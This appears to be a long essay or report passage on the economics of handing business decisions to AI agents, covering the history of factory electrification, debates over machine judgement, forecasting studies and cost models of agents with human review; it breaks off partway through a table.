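Early factory electrification offers a historical comparison. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how, before electrification, a steam engine or water wheel drove a whole factory. It turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory.

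Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even a 25 per cent saving cut total costs by less than 1 per cent. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit for time, since speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took.

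Factories gained more when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order they were used, move them when the work changed, and run cranes through the space where the shafts had been. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

Electric motors took decades to spread. They supplied less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and about 78 per cent in 1929. David and Wright, in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, calculate that US manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. According to the economic historian Paul David, quoted in *The Dynamo,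 the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the delay occurred because replacing factories that still worked was not profitable.

In *AI isn’t changing how companies work. It’s changing what a company is*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) complains that most companies have made a similar mistake by adding AI to their old approval chains and reports. His example is the sales forecast, for which salespeople enter guesses, managers reinterpret them, and executives meet to negotiate a number. Automating each step would only produce a bad forecast sooner, whereas a system that observed what buyers do might make the meeting unnecessary.

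Some evidence suggests that how work is arranged matters for AI, as it did for motors. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that the steps AI carries out tend to be next to one another, and that AI does a smaller share of a job when the steps suited to it are scattered. A firm may therefore gain by regrouping the steps before automating them.

The comparison only partly supports the busywork argument. Engineers and owners had to redesign the factories, and they needed judgement to see what the motors made possible. But the productivity gains did come, and firms can rearrange software faster than buildings. The Next Web reports that in March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful economy-wide link between AI adoption and productivity. That result would be unsurprising whether adoption is still at an early stage or the gains will never arrive.

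### Testing ideas instead of predicting them

When agents make execution cheap, a firm can try an idea instead of predicting whether it will work. Suppose a firm has thirty product ideas, three of which would succeed, but cannot tell which. It has agents prepare a small trial of each. If good ideas pass the trial 80 per cent of the time and bad ones 20 per cent, about eight ideas will pass on average, of which 2.4 will be good. If the firm launches only the ideas that pass, about 31 per cent of its launches will succeed, compared with 10 per cent without the trials.

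This is a strong reply for products that a firm can test quickly and drop cheaply. Messer warns that a company that treats every low-risk experiment as a major decision will learn more slowly than its competitors. But a firm cannot try out some decisions before committing to them, such as signing a ten-year lease, and trials do not help if all thirty ideas are bad.

Someone also has to think of the ideas. In a model by Agrawal and colleagues, a tool that makes improvements easier to carry out helps everyone, but it is worth more to people who are better at noticing what to improve, so it increases the advantage of good judgement.

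### When routine work loses the money

The busywork argument also depends on the assumption that firms fail mainly because they make bad decisions. Some firms have a sound product but lose money on administration. Suppose a grocery distributor has sales of $10 million and costs of $9.8 million, including $1 million for ordering, invoicing and chasing late payments. If agents cut that $1 million by 30 per cent, profit rises from $200,000 to $500,000, even if the firm's decisions about what to sell don't improve.

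In *Why AI-driven enterprises are the future of entrepreneurship*, Vereckey reports a comparison of two real firms by Paul Cheek, who teaches entrepreneurship at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Bench, a bookkeeping company, had as little as $23,000 of recurring revenue per employee before it filed for bankruptcy in January 2025. Bolt.new, which sells an AI tool for building apps, had $1.3 million per employee two months later. The comparison proves little, because the two firms sold different things and revenue is not profit. Bench may have had too many clerks or charged too little.

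The distributor's savings may not last either. Its rivals can use the same agents, and competition may force it to pass the $300,000 on to the shops as lower prices. Messer similarly argues that an AI model will not give a firm a lasting advantage if every competitor can rent it. A firm might therefore need to automate its busywork to survive, but still need something else to do better than its rivals.

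### When people cause the delay

In the Amdahl example, deciding takes 30 days whatever the agents do. Cheek argues in *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, that much of this time is wasted. In a traditional company, several layers of managers summarise and debate information as it travels up, and by the time a decision comes back down, the market has changed. He calls the burden of these layers "structural debt". If 20 of the 30 days were spent waiting for reports and meetings, and agents removed that wait, the project would take 17 days, making it 5.9 times faster than at first instead of 2.7 times.

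Cheek thinks the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on human approval for decisions a machine could have made sooner, such as price adjustments, supply routes and customer queries. He compares automating these decisions to a car's emergency brake, which acts before the driver has noticed the danger. The comparison fits some of them better than others. Everyone agrees on what the brake is for, and engineers can test it thousands of times. But a higher price for lamps may raise this month's profit and drive away next year's customers, and firms differ on how to weigh the two.

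He would keep people involved in decisions where delegating to AI could do serious harm. He also warns of a "reliability tax", meaning that people may at first spend longer auditing an agent's output than doing the work would have taken. In the talk that Vereckey describes, Cheek went further and imagined an AI chief executive that resets priorities every 30 milliseconds. This would help only if useful information arrived that often. Otherwise, the constant resets might interrupt work that was worth finishing.

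A firm can check its records to see whether an approval step is worth the delay. If a manager has approved the last 500 price changes without altering any, her approval probably adds little. If she instead stopped two that would have driven away the firm's largest customer, delaying the other 498 by a day could be worthwhile.

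## Can a machine judge, or does it only carry out someone else's judgement?

Taking a manager's approval out of price changes makes sense only if the agent sets prices about as well as she does. Peter Klein accepts that it might. In his August 2026 article for Baylor University, he writes that AI "excels at derived judgment", because it can compare options, test scenarios and recommend prices under criteria that people have set. But he denies that it can replace human judgement altogether, for three reasons:

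1. AI cannot choose the ends that a firm pursues.
2. AI cannot take responsibility for a decision.
3. AI cannot remove Knightian uncertainty.

A machine might forecast sales better than any manager and still have no goals of its own, so deciding who should choose a firm's goals requires evidence other than forecasting results.

### Who chooses the ends?

Klein follows the economist Ludwig von Mises, who defined action as purposeful behaviour aimed at chosen ends. An agent could work out the cheapest way for a grocery distributor to supply two hundred small shops, but someone would first have to decide to supply small shops.

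If Klein is right, his claim rules out replacing the owner with AI, but hardly anyone else. The depot manager, the head of pricing and the buyers all work towards goals that other people set, and Klein says AI does this kind of work well. A distributor with one owner and 500 employees could hand all 500 people's decisions to agents without contradicting his first claim. He would still object, because he wants an accountable person to make the final decision.

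Ends and means are also hard to separate. Keeping small shops supplied is an end for the depot manager, but for the owner it may only be a means of earning a living, and she might stop if supplying households paid better. If she told an agent to earn as much as it lawfully could over ten years, the agent would have to decide whether to serve small shops at all, and she would have chosen only an aim that nearly every owner shares. The first claim therefore leaves people less to decide if agents can successfully follow more general instructions.

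An owner may also unknowingly adopt ends that were trained into a model. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that companies selling AI models train them towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm before any customer uses them. Park put 20 business dilemmas to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and versions of Meta's Llama from before and after this training. The training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. GPT and Claude were at least as rigid as the trained Llama. Park also asked the models to rank a firm's stakeholders, and found that the training changed which ones Llama favoured but did not make it neutral.

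Park measures this rigidity by how far a model's behaviour has to move before it stops preferring its usual option. If the model normally picks that option with probability *p*, the smallest sufficient shift is

−½ ln[4*p*(1 − *p*)]

This is 0.51 when *p* is 0.9 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.99, so a nearly certain model needs a push about three times as large. A distributor that asks such a model whether to cut drivers' hours or raise prices may get an answer based on the vendor's ranking of workers and customers. Klein could reply that people at the vendor chose those values. That is true, but the distributor's owner did not choose them.

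### Does a decision-maker need something to lose?

The economic version of Klein's second claim goes back to Knight's view that the people who direct a business must bear its losses. An agent owns nothing, so it has nothing to lose. (Who is liable in law is a separate matter.)

However, bearing a loss is different from choosing well. A property consultant who loses nothing if a depot fails may still recommend a better one than an owner who has mortgaged her house would pick. Having something at stake might make people more careful, but that is a claim about incentives that experiments can test. If agents did choose better, an owner could accept responsibility for their choices, as she already does for her employees', and seldom overrule them. She would keep the formal authority, but the agents would have most of the real authority. Park warns of the same outcome when a system selects the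 options that managers see, even if managers still approve every decision.

Responsibility may matter more for persuading others to go along with a plan. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans models strategists who need other people to accept and carry out their plans. He assumes that AI is strong where data are plentiful but lacks credibility where a decision calls for judgement. A driver might agree to give up a steady route if the owner has staked her savings on home deliveries, but refuse if the plan comes from an AI agent with nothing at stake. The agent's plan would then be less likely to work, even if it was the better one.

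### Believing more than the evidence supports

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that machines judge badly in the cases where judgement matters most. A language model learns statistical patterns in what people have already written, so its answers roughly reflect what people know so far. Any learner that fits its beliefs to the data has no reason to hold a belief that the data do not yet support. Felin and Holweg think new knowledge often begins with such a belief, and they call the mismatch between belief and data "data-belief asymmetry". The person who holds the belief has a theory about causes that suggests which experiment to try next.

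Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that people never would. Lord Kelvin also declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley failed in front of a large audience nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Anyone who relied on this evidence, especially the opinions of eminent scientists, would have bet against the Wrights. LeConte had found a real correlation between weight and flight, but he was wrong about what makes flight possible.

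A similar case in business might be an owner who wants to deliver groceries to households after five other firms have tried and failed. An agent that had learned from those failures would probably advise against it. But the owner may think all five failed because their vans went out half empty, and that she can fill hers by delivering to shops on the same trip. She could test this on one route before buying more vans.

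Felin takes the argument further in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate among strategy and AI scholars. He imagines a language model trained on all the scientific writing available in 1633, which would have dismissed Galileo's view that the Earth moves around the Sun. Researchers in Zurich have since built similar models, called Ranke-4B, which learn only from texts written before cutoff dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. Felin regards them as a way to test his claim.

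Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the flight example because the belief turned out to be true, which weakens it as evidence. Many inventors were just as convinced as the Wrights and crashed. An investor who backed every founder defying the evidence would soon run out of money. To show that people are good at this kind of judgement, we would need to know how often such beliefs prove right, and neither the paper nor the debate gives a figure.

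The strategy scholar Felipe Csaszar replies that people, too, learn only from past experience. He expects AI to find new strategies by different means, such as generating and evaluating millions of combinations of business models and markets, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. In 2026 AI systems also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which contradicts the 2024 paper's claim that a language model cannot solve new problems. The proofs do not settle the argument about business, because a computer can check a proof at once, whereas the owner of a new depot may wait years to learn whether she chose well.

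### The entrepreneur of the gaps

*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026), a paper from Southern Methodist University's business school, asks whether anything could disprove the claim that only humans have entrepreneurial judgement. The title alludes to the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. Someone could defend human judgement in the same way. Once software learns to forecast demand, forecasting no longer counts as judgement, and once it learns to choose products, choosing them no longer counts either. No advance in software could disprove this defence, but it doesn't help a firm work out what it can safely automate.

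The paper tries to make the claim falsifiable and concludes that it is already being falsified by any testable standard. Its criticism of the older literature has some basis. Rapp (2022), in *From Knightian uncertainty to real‐structuredness*, notes that scholars who base entrepreneurship on judgement have left the notion "virtually a black box", describing what judgement does in more detail than what it is.

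Part of the SMU argument relies on a close relationship between judgement and search, as the economist George Stigler described it. Stigler's buyer does not know which seller is cheapest, and keeps asking for quotes until the expected saving from one more is less than the cost of getting it. Suppose a shop wants forty lamps, and wholesale prices are spread evenly between $10 and $20. The expected lowest price after *n* quotes is 10 + 10/(*n* + 1) dollars, so on forty lamps one more quote saves an average of

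400 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) dollars

The fourth quote saves $20 and the fifth about $13. A shopkeeper whose time costs $15 a quote should stop at four, while an agent that gets quotes for ten cents each should get 62. If entrepreneurs find opportunities in much the same way, a machine that searches more cheaply should find more of them. The paper also compares the architecture of large language models to constrained maximisation, the standard economic account of choice, in which people get as much of what they want as their limits allow.

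But the lamp buyer knows how prices are distributed and that a lower price is better. Knight's manufacturer has no such distribution, and an entrepreneur may not know what she is looking for until she sees it. A defender of Klein could accept that machines search better but say that judgement is deciding where to search and what counts as a find. The phrase "by whatever falsifiable standard" is also too strong. One testable standard would be whether an agent can set a firm's goals without being told to, and experiments in which researchers set the goal cannot test this.

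### Forecasting which ventures will succeed

Klein's third claim is true of people as well as machines. A manager who signs a ten-year lease doesn't know the probabilities either. A firm needs to know whether people or machines get better results when the probabilities are unknown.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared human and AI forecasts of which of 30 US technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected every forecast between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, and posted the forecasts publicly before the results came in.

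Each of 19 language models read anonymous 500-word summaries of 30 projects and compared every project with every other one in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. The researchers gave 346 managers three of these comparisons each and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

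| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the result | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 would mean no relation, while guessing would put half the pairs in the right order. Twelve of the 19 models did better than the best investor. Combined forecasts from models and people did no better than the best model alone. Each investor could win an extra $400 for the best ranking, while the models had nothing at stake, so a forecaster could do well at this task without facing any consequences.

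The gap between the best model and the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001). The gap between the best model and the best investor is less certain (*p* = 0.063), and the comparison somewhat favours the models, because the best of 19 models is more likely to have been lucky than the best of three investors. Oddly, Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, scored 0.55, while the much larger Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than two of the three investors. An AI model also wrote the summaries, which left out the pictures and videos that real backers see, so people might have done better with the original pages.

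Csaszar and colleagues present the contest as a test of judgement under Knightian uncertainty, but it falls between what Knight called risk and uncertainty. Nobody could calculate the odds for a particular project, but Kickstarter had already hosted many campaigns, so a forecaster could learn what successful ones tend to have in common. An owner considering turning a grocery distributor into a home-delivery service has far fewer cases to learn from. Also, other people had thought of the projects for the forecasters, and the researchers had chosen how to measure success.

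Choosing from a list of ideas may still be a scarcer skill than coming up with them. An article about *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, a paper in the *Journal of Management Studies*, argues that generative AI has made new business ideas plentiful, so entrepreneurs now have to work out which ones are real opportunities. The Kickstarter results suggest that models can help with part of that problem too.

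Two other studies tested models on making plans. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), experienced investors on average preferred business plans written by a language model to plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. The investors' approval doesn't show that the plans would have worked. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models play a business-school simulation in which a battery company must balance profit from existing products against investment in a new technology over several periods. They masked identifying terms so that the models could not rely on having read about the exercise. According to Csaszar and colleagues, the models outperformed human players. A simulation produces actual results, but its designers wrote the rules, so it can't include possibilities they never considered.

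### When every firm lets AI choose its strategy

An agent might beat managers at choosing among known strategies and still miss the best one. In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, Neshenko and Ryall (2026) built a mathematical model of an industry in which every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent has a catalogue of business models, which may contain trillions of options. The agent predicts the consequences of each, picks the one that looks most profitable over its planning period, observes what happens and updates its predictions. It never learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

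Neshenko and Ryall prove that such an industry eventually settles into a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and chooses what is best according to those predictions. But its predictions about business models it has never tried can stay wrong forever, because it gets no evidence that would correct them.

They illustrate this with two firms that sell the same product, which costs $10 a unit to make (the dollars are added here). The price is $100 minus $1 for each unit the firms produce between them. Each firm's agent can choose a low output of 22.5 units, a medium output of 30 or a high output of 45. Both agents start with profit estimates of $837 for low output and $778 for medium output, so both choose low. The price is then usually $55 and each firm earns about $1,013, which confirms low output as a good choice. An agent that switched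 to medium output while its rival stayed at low would earn $1,125, but neither switches because the estimate for medium output remains $778. Customers therefore pay the price a cartel would charge, although the agents have never communicated.

In the model, a human manager can break the deadlock by adding a business model that was not in the catalogue, which makes the agents start learning again. But she may prefer not to. Suppose a search for a cheaper way of working succeeds with probability *η* and saves *s* a year. The agents need *d* years to relearn, and the manager values a dollar next year at *δ* dollars today. The industry returns to its comfortable high prices with probability *ω*, and otherwise falls into harsh competition. The search costs *K*, she expects to lose *φ* from rivals' reactions and other disruption, and carrying on as before is worth *V*. She should search only if

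*ηδ*ᵈ(2*ω* − 1)*s*/(1 − *δ*) > *K* + *φ* + *η*(1 − *δ*ᵈ)*V*

She has less reason to disturb the agents the better they have done. With invented values of *η* = 0.5, *s* = $2 million, *δ* = 0.95, *d* = 2 and *ω* = 0.9, the left side is about $14.4 million. If *V* is $100 million, the last term on the right is $4.9 million, so the search is worthwhile if *K* and *φ* together are below about $9.6 million. If *V* is $400 million, the last term alone is $19.5 million, so she should not search even if it costs nothing.

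This gives people an important job, but Neshenko and Ryall assume that people can do it. They stipulate that humans can sense that their picture of the world is incomplete and that present AI cannot, and they leave open whether this difference will last. Some of their evidence is dated. They cite a 2023 comparison in which AI did much worse than people on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, but AI scores on those puzzles have risen sharply since. People can fall into the same trap as machines. Neshenko and Ryall mention earlier research in which managers, who also learned only from what they had tried, kept investing too little in better processes.

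### Aristotle, an AI adviser for strategists

AI can also improve a manager's judgement while she keeps the decision. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, designed a system called Aristotle to do this. Its ten specialised AI assistants help a manager state a problem, propose a theory of why a strategy would create value, and test that theory. The design follows Felin's view that strategy needs causal theories.

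In December 2024 the researchers tested a reduced version of Aristotle that had three assistants. They used 976 managers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each manager wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, estimated its chance of success, and then revised both. One group revised alone, another with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the third with Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o. Two experts graded every plan from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it came from.

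The table gives the effect of each kind of help compared with revising alone. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Managers | Help | Own estimate of success (percentage points) | Experts' grade (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 976 | GPT-4o | +1.7 | +0.26* |
| All 976 | Aristotle | +3.3* | −0.03 |
| 184 with ten or more years of managing | GPT-4o | +0.8 | +0.20 |
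| 184 with ten or more years of managing | Aristotle | +4.0 | +0.42* |
| 113 with PhDs | GPT-4o | +4.7* | +0.55 |
| 113 with PhDs | Aristotle | +8.4* | +0.16 |

On average, Aristotle made managers more optimistic without improving their plans, while the ordinary chatbot improved the plans a little. Managers with PhDs became much more optimistic with Aristotle, and 64 per cent of them asked it only one question. Experienced managers wrote better plans with it, and more often asked it to evaluate or refine their ideas. Camuffo and colleagues say that these managers improved "without confidence inflation", but in their own results the managers' confidence in the plan rose by a statistically significant 0.39 points on a seven-point scale.

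The experiment provides little evidence on whether a machine could have made the plan alone, since no group left the work entirely to AI. It also used a model that is now two years old, a stripped-down system and a fairly simple problem. The finding about experienced managers comes from one of several subgroups, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, AI advice may improve judgement most in people who already have some.

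### What would count as machine judgement?

To test derived judgement, researchers could have agents and competent managers make the same real decisions, with the same information and powers, and compare the results. The test should include cases where the past is misleading, such as a new tax or a rival's collapse. If agents still did at least as well as the managers in those cases, it would be hard to argue that they only repeat old patterns. If they lost their lead whenever conditions changed, that would strongly support Felin and Holweg's argument.

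Researchers could test Felin and Holweg's theory more directly with a model trained only on texts from before a cutoff date, such as 1913. They could give it a list of ideas that experts of the time rejected, some of which later proved right, and ask which ideas it would back and what experiment it would run first. They would have to count the bad ideas it backed as well as the good ones, and put the same questions to people who did not know the answers. If a small model such as Ranke-4B failed, a larger one might still succeed.

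The Turing test judges a machine's intelligence by how well it uses language. *Are Language Models Intelligent Enough for Entrepreneurial Work?* proposes narrower versions of the test for particular entrepreneurial tasks. One of its studies found that a language model could competently write and refine the stories that entrepreneurs tell about their ventures. Passing such a test shows that a machine can do that task, but a persuasive story may only help a bad venture lose more money.

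Original judgement is the hardest to test. Suppose an owner gave an agent money and a very general aim, and the agent left the business it started in, entered one that nobody had suggested, kept to it through early losses and eventually prospered. If many agents did this, and did it more often than human founders with similar resources, most people would call it judgement. Klein could still answer that the owner supplied the end by asking for a profit. But then no behaviour by a machine working for an owner could count against his first claim, which would be a definition with no bearing on how well such a firm would do.

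Rare decisions also make the evidence slow to collect. Csaszar argues that AI will learn strategy only if scholars make its results easier to verify. The introduction to the journal issue containing the debate, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Suppose good managers get half of their large decisions right and an agent would get 60 per cent right. A standard statistical test would need about 390 decisions from each to detect the difference reliably. A shop makes that many stocking decisions in a few months, but for a choice as rare as entering a new line of business, researchers would have to pool results from hundreds of firms.

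## When does it pay a firm to hand a decision to an agent?

A firm that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times can count its errors and compare the cost of an agent with the cost of a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop decides whether to grant refunds. An employee's time costs $6 per request, and the employee gets 2 per cent of requests wrong. An agent costs 10 cents per request and gets 4 per cent wrong. For another $2, an employee can review the agent's decision before it takes effect. Each wrong decision that gets through costs the shop *L*, because it has either paid a cheat or lost an honest customer.

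Suppose the reviewer catches 75 per cent of the agent's errors, so that 1 per cent of decisions are still wrong. The expected cost of a decision in dollars is then:

- Employee: 6 + 0.02*L*
- Agent alone: 0.10 + 0.04*L*
- Agent with review: 2.10 + 0.01*L*

Review costs $2 and saves 0.03*L*, so it pays once *L* is above 2/0.03, or about $67. Below that, the agent alone is cheapest. The employee is never the cheapest option, because the agent with review costs less to run and makes fewer errors.

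If the reviewer catches only 25 per cent of the errors, 3 per cent of decisions are still wrong and the last line becomes 2.10 + 0.03*L*. Review now saves only 0.01*L*, so it pays only when *L* is above $200. The employee gets only 2 per cent of decisions wrong and becomes cheapest when *L* is above $390, because 6 + 0.02*L* is then less than 2.10 + 0.03*L*.

| Cost of an error | Employee | Agent alone | Agent, reviewer catches 75% | Agent, reviewer catches 25% |
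|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $7.00 | $2.10 | $2.60 | $3.60 |
| $100 | $8.00 | $4.10 | $3.10 | $5.10 |
| $300 | $12.00 | $12.10 | $5.10 | $11.10 |
| $500 | $16.00 | $20.10 | $7.10 | $17.10 |

The agent is the same in the last two columns, so whether the shop should still have employees making refund decisions depends on how good the reviewer is. A reviewer who catches half the errors brings the agent's error rate down to the employee's 2 per cent, at a lower cost. A reviewer who catches fewer than about 17 per cent of them is not worth paying for at any value of *L*.

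Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If the reviewer who catches 75 per cent of errors also reverses 1 per cent of correct decisions, the final error rate almost doubles, from 1 to 1.96 per cent, and review pays only when *L* is above about $98. Since *L* differs between refunds, the shop could let the agent decide refunds on cheap lamps alone and send those on expensive lamps to a reviewer.

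### Adding risk to the price

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, put this comparison in a general form. Moving work from a person to an AI agent lowers a firm's total cost if and only if

*C*′ + *λR*′ < *C* + *λR*

Here *C* is the direct cost of the person and *R* the risk of using that person, while *C*′ and *R*′ are the same quantities for the agent. The factor *λ* converts risk into money. In the refund example without review, the risks are the error rates and *λ* is *L*, so the agent is cheaper than the employee when *L* is below $295. Banerjee and colleagues divide the agent's risk into reliability, compliance with the law, and reputation, and each firm chooses its own weights for these. A drug company might weight compliance so heavily that it keeps a person in a job an agent could do for a fraction of the wage.

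In this model, a firm should give a whole task to whoever has the lowest risk-adjusted cost, and split it only if two costs are equal or a rule requires human involvement. A small improvement in an agent can therefore shift a large amount of work. When *L* is $300 and there is no review, the employee costs $12.00 per refund and the agent $12.10. If the agent's error rate falls from 4 to 3.9 per cent, its cost drops to $11.80, and the shop should give the agent every refund. Banerjee and colleagues point out that real firms may change more gradually, because tasks differ and switching has costs.

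Firm size also matters, because an agent's direct cost includes a share of the fixed cost of developing it. Suppose the shop pays $49,000 to set up its refund agent. When *L* is $50, the agent saves $4.90 per refund after subtracting the cost of its extra errors, so the shop needs 10,000 refunds to recover the setup cost. A chain of shops might process that many in a month, while a single shop might never do so.

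The principle is close to a definition, since it amounts to choosing the cheaper option after counting every cost. Its practical use is to make the firm put a figure on risk. The model's other results depend more on its assumptions. Banerjee and colleagues find that people above a certain skill level cost more than a given agent, but they hold risk constant, so extra skill raises the wage without preventing any errors. They also show that firms may need fewer layers of management once AI is available, but the theorem assumes most of this conclusion by assuming that a firm with more layers than it needed before AI can remove one without raising its costs.

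### Why a firm might keep authority from a more accurate AI

An employee's error rate may depend on what the firm hands to the agent. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies a firm whose employee makes less effort when an AI is likely to make the decision. It adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority by replacing the superior's own investigation with an AI.

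The AI finds the firm's best option, worth *B*, with probability *E* and at no extra cost. The employee, whose favourite is worth *αB* to the firm, learns what the options are worth with probability *e*. If the AI has authority, the firm's expected payoff is the superior's in the original model, without the cost of investigating:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

If she has authority, she chooses her favourite when she is informed and follows the AI when she isn't, and the firm's payoff is

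*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

When the AI decides, her reward for learning is proportional to 1 − *E*, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. When she decides, it is proportional to 1 − *βE*, where *β* is the value to her of the firm's best option as a share of the value to her of her favourite. Since *β* is at most 1, she works at least as hard when she decides as when the AI does.

Suppose a shop needs a new lamp supplier. The best supplier is worth $100 to the shop and the buyer's favourite is worth $90, so *α* is 0.9. Let *β* be 0.5. The AI finds the best supplier 60 per cent of the time. Without an AI, the buyer would learn enough to choose 80 per cent of the time, and if her reward falls, that chance falls in proportion.

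| Who decides | How often the buyer is informed | Expected value to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, without AI | 80% | $72.00 |
| AI, with the buyer as a backup | 32% | $71.52 |
| Buyer, with the AI as a backup | 56% | $76.80 |

The shop should leave the decision to the buyer, with the AI as a backup, even though the AI then finds the best supplier more often than she does (60 per cent of the time against 56). If the AI decides, the buyer in effect falls "asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues put it, so the shop does slightly worse than with no AI. With these numbers, the AI should decide only if it finds the best supplier more than 87.5 per cent of the time.

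The model also implies that a firm may want a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one biased towards options its employees dislike, so that they work harder to avoid its recommendations. Athey and colleagues call the second kind "antagonistic AI".

The same problem can affect refunds. Suppose a shop buys a better agent that gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong instead of 4, but the reviewer, who now seldom finds an error, becomes less careful and catches 25 per cent of errors instead of 75. Uncaught errors then rise from 1 per cent of all decisions to 1.5 per cent, even though the agent is more accurate.

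The model leaves out other ways a firm can keep people alert. Its employee cares only about which option the firm chooses and how hard she has to work, but a real firm could pay reviewers for each error they catch, or test them by adding known errors to the queue. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs. Little research covers how firms should divide authority in practice. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on designing workplaces around people and AI, and found that only 14 dealt with who has the authority to decide.

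### Passing on only the hard cases

Reviewing every decision is expensive, so a firm might have agents deal with ordinary cases and pass on the ones they cannot solve. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model an economy in which firms work this way. Each person can solve a share *z* of the problems that come up. Those who know less become "workers", who tackle problems directly. Those who know more become "solvers", who help when workers get stuck. Each request for help takes up a fraction *h* of a solver's time, so one solver can support

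1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. If *h* is 0.5 and the workers solve 60 per cent of problems alone, a solver can support five of them. If she can solve 90 per cent of problems, the six people together complete 4.5 pieces of work in the time it takes to attempt one, compared with 3.9 if everyone worked alone.

Now suppose AI agents can solve 80 per cent of problems. They ask for help half as often, so the solver can support ten of them, and together they complete nine pieces of work. Computing power is plentiful in the model and competition sets an agent's rent at what it would produce alone, so renting the ten agents costs the equivalent of eight pieces. That leaves one piece for the solver, which comes from the problems the agents cannot solve and is slightly more than the 0.9 she would complete alone.

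In Ide and Talamàs's model, an agent that knows only as much as a typical worker moves some people from routine work into solving problems, while one that knows as much as a problem-solver moves some people back into routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases, but the least knowledgeable gain only if the AI is good enough to help them. Limiting AI to advice favours the least knowledgeable, because it no longer competes with them for routine work, but it lowers total output. A firm that allows its agents only to advise therefore gives up some production in the model.

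The model assumes that workers always notice when they are stuck and ask for help, so they never get something wrong without realising it. But a refund agent can pay a dishonest customer without any sign of a mistake, so the case never reaches a person. If the agent's errors are mostly of this kind, the firm must go back to reviewing decisions that look correct.

Ide and Talamàs also rank knowledge on a single scale, so anyone who knows more than the AI can solve everything that it can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) allows people and machines to know different things. In one case, where the machine tries each problem first, a person's wage equals the probability that she succeeds when the AI has failed. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 problems and an employee could solve 60. If she can solve 20 of the agent's 30 failures, her success rate on those is 67 per cent, higher than her usual 60.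 If she can solve only ten, it is 33 per cent. A firm choosing who should handle its agent's failures therefore needs to know how well people do on those problems, because their overall record may be a poor guide.

### Checking only the last step

Many decisions are part of a longer piece of work. A data scientist, for example, might choose a question, find data, analyse them, write a report and present it. Demirer and colleagues model a firm that can let AI carry out several steps in a row, while a person checks only the final output. If the check fails, the AI starts the whole chain again. When one check takes *t* minutes and the steps succeed with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the expected human time is

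*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … )

They give an example with three steps. The units here are minutes.

| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

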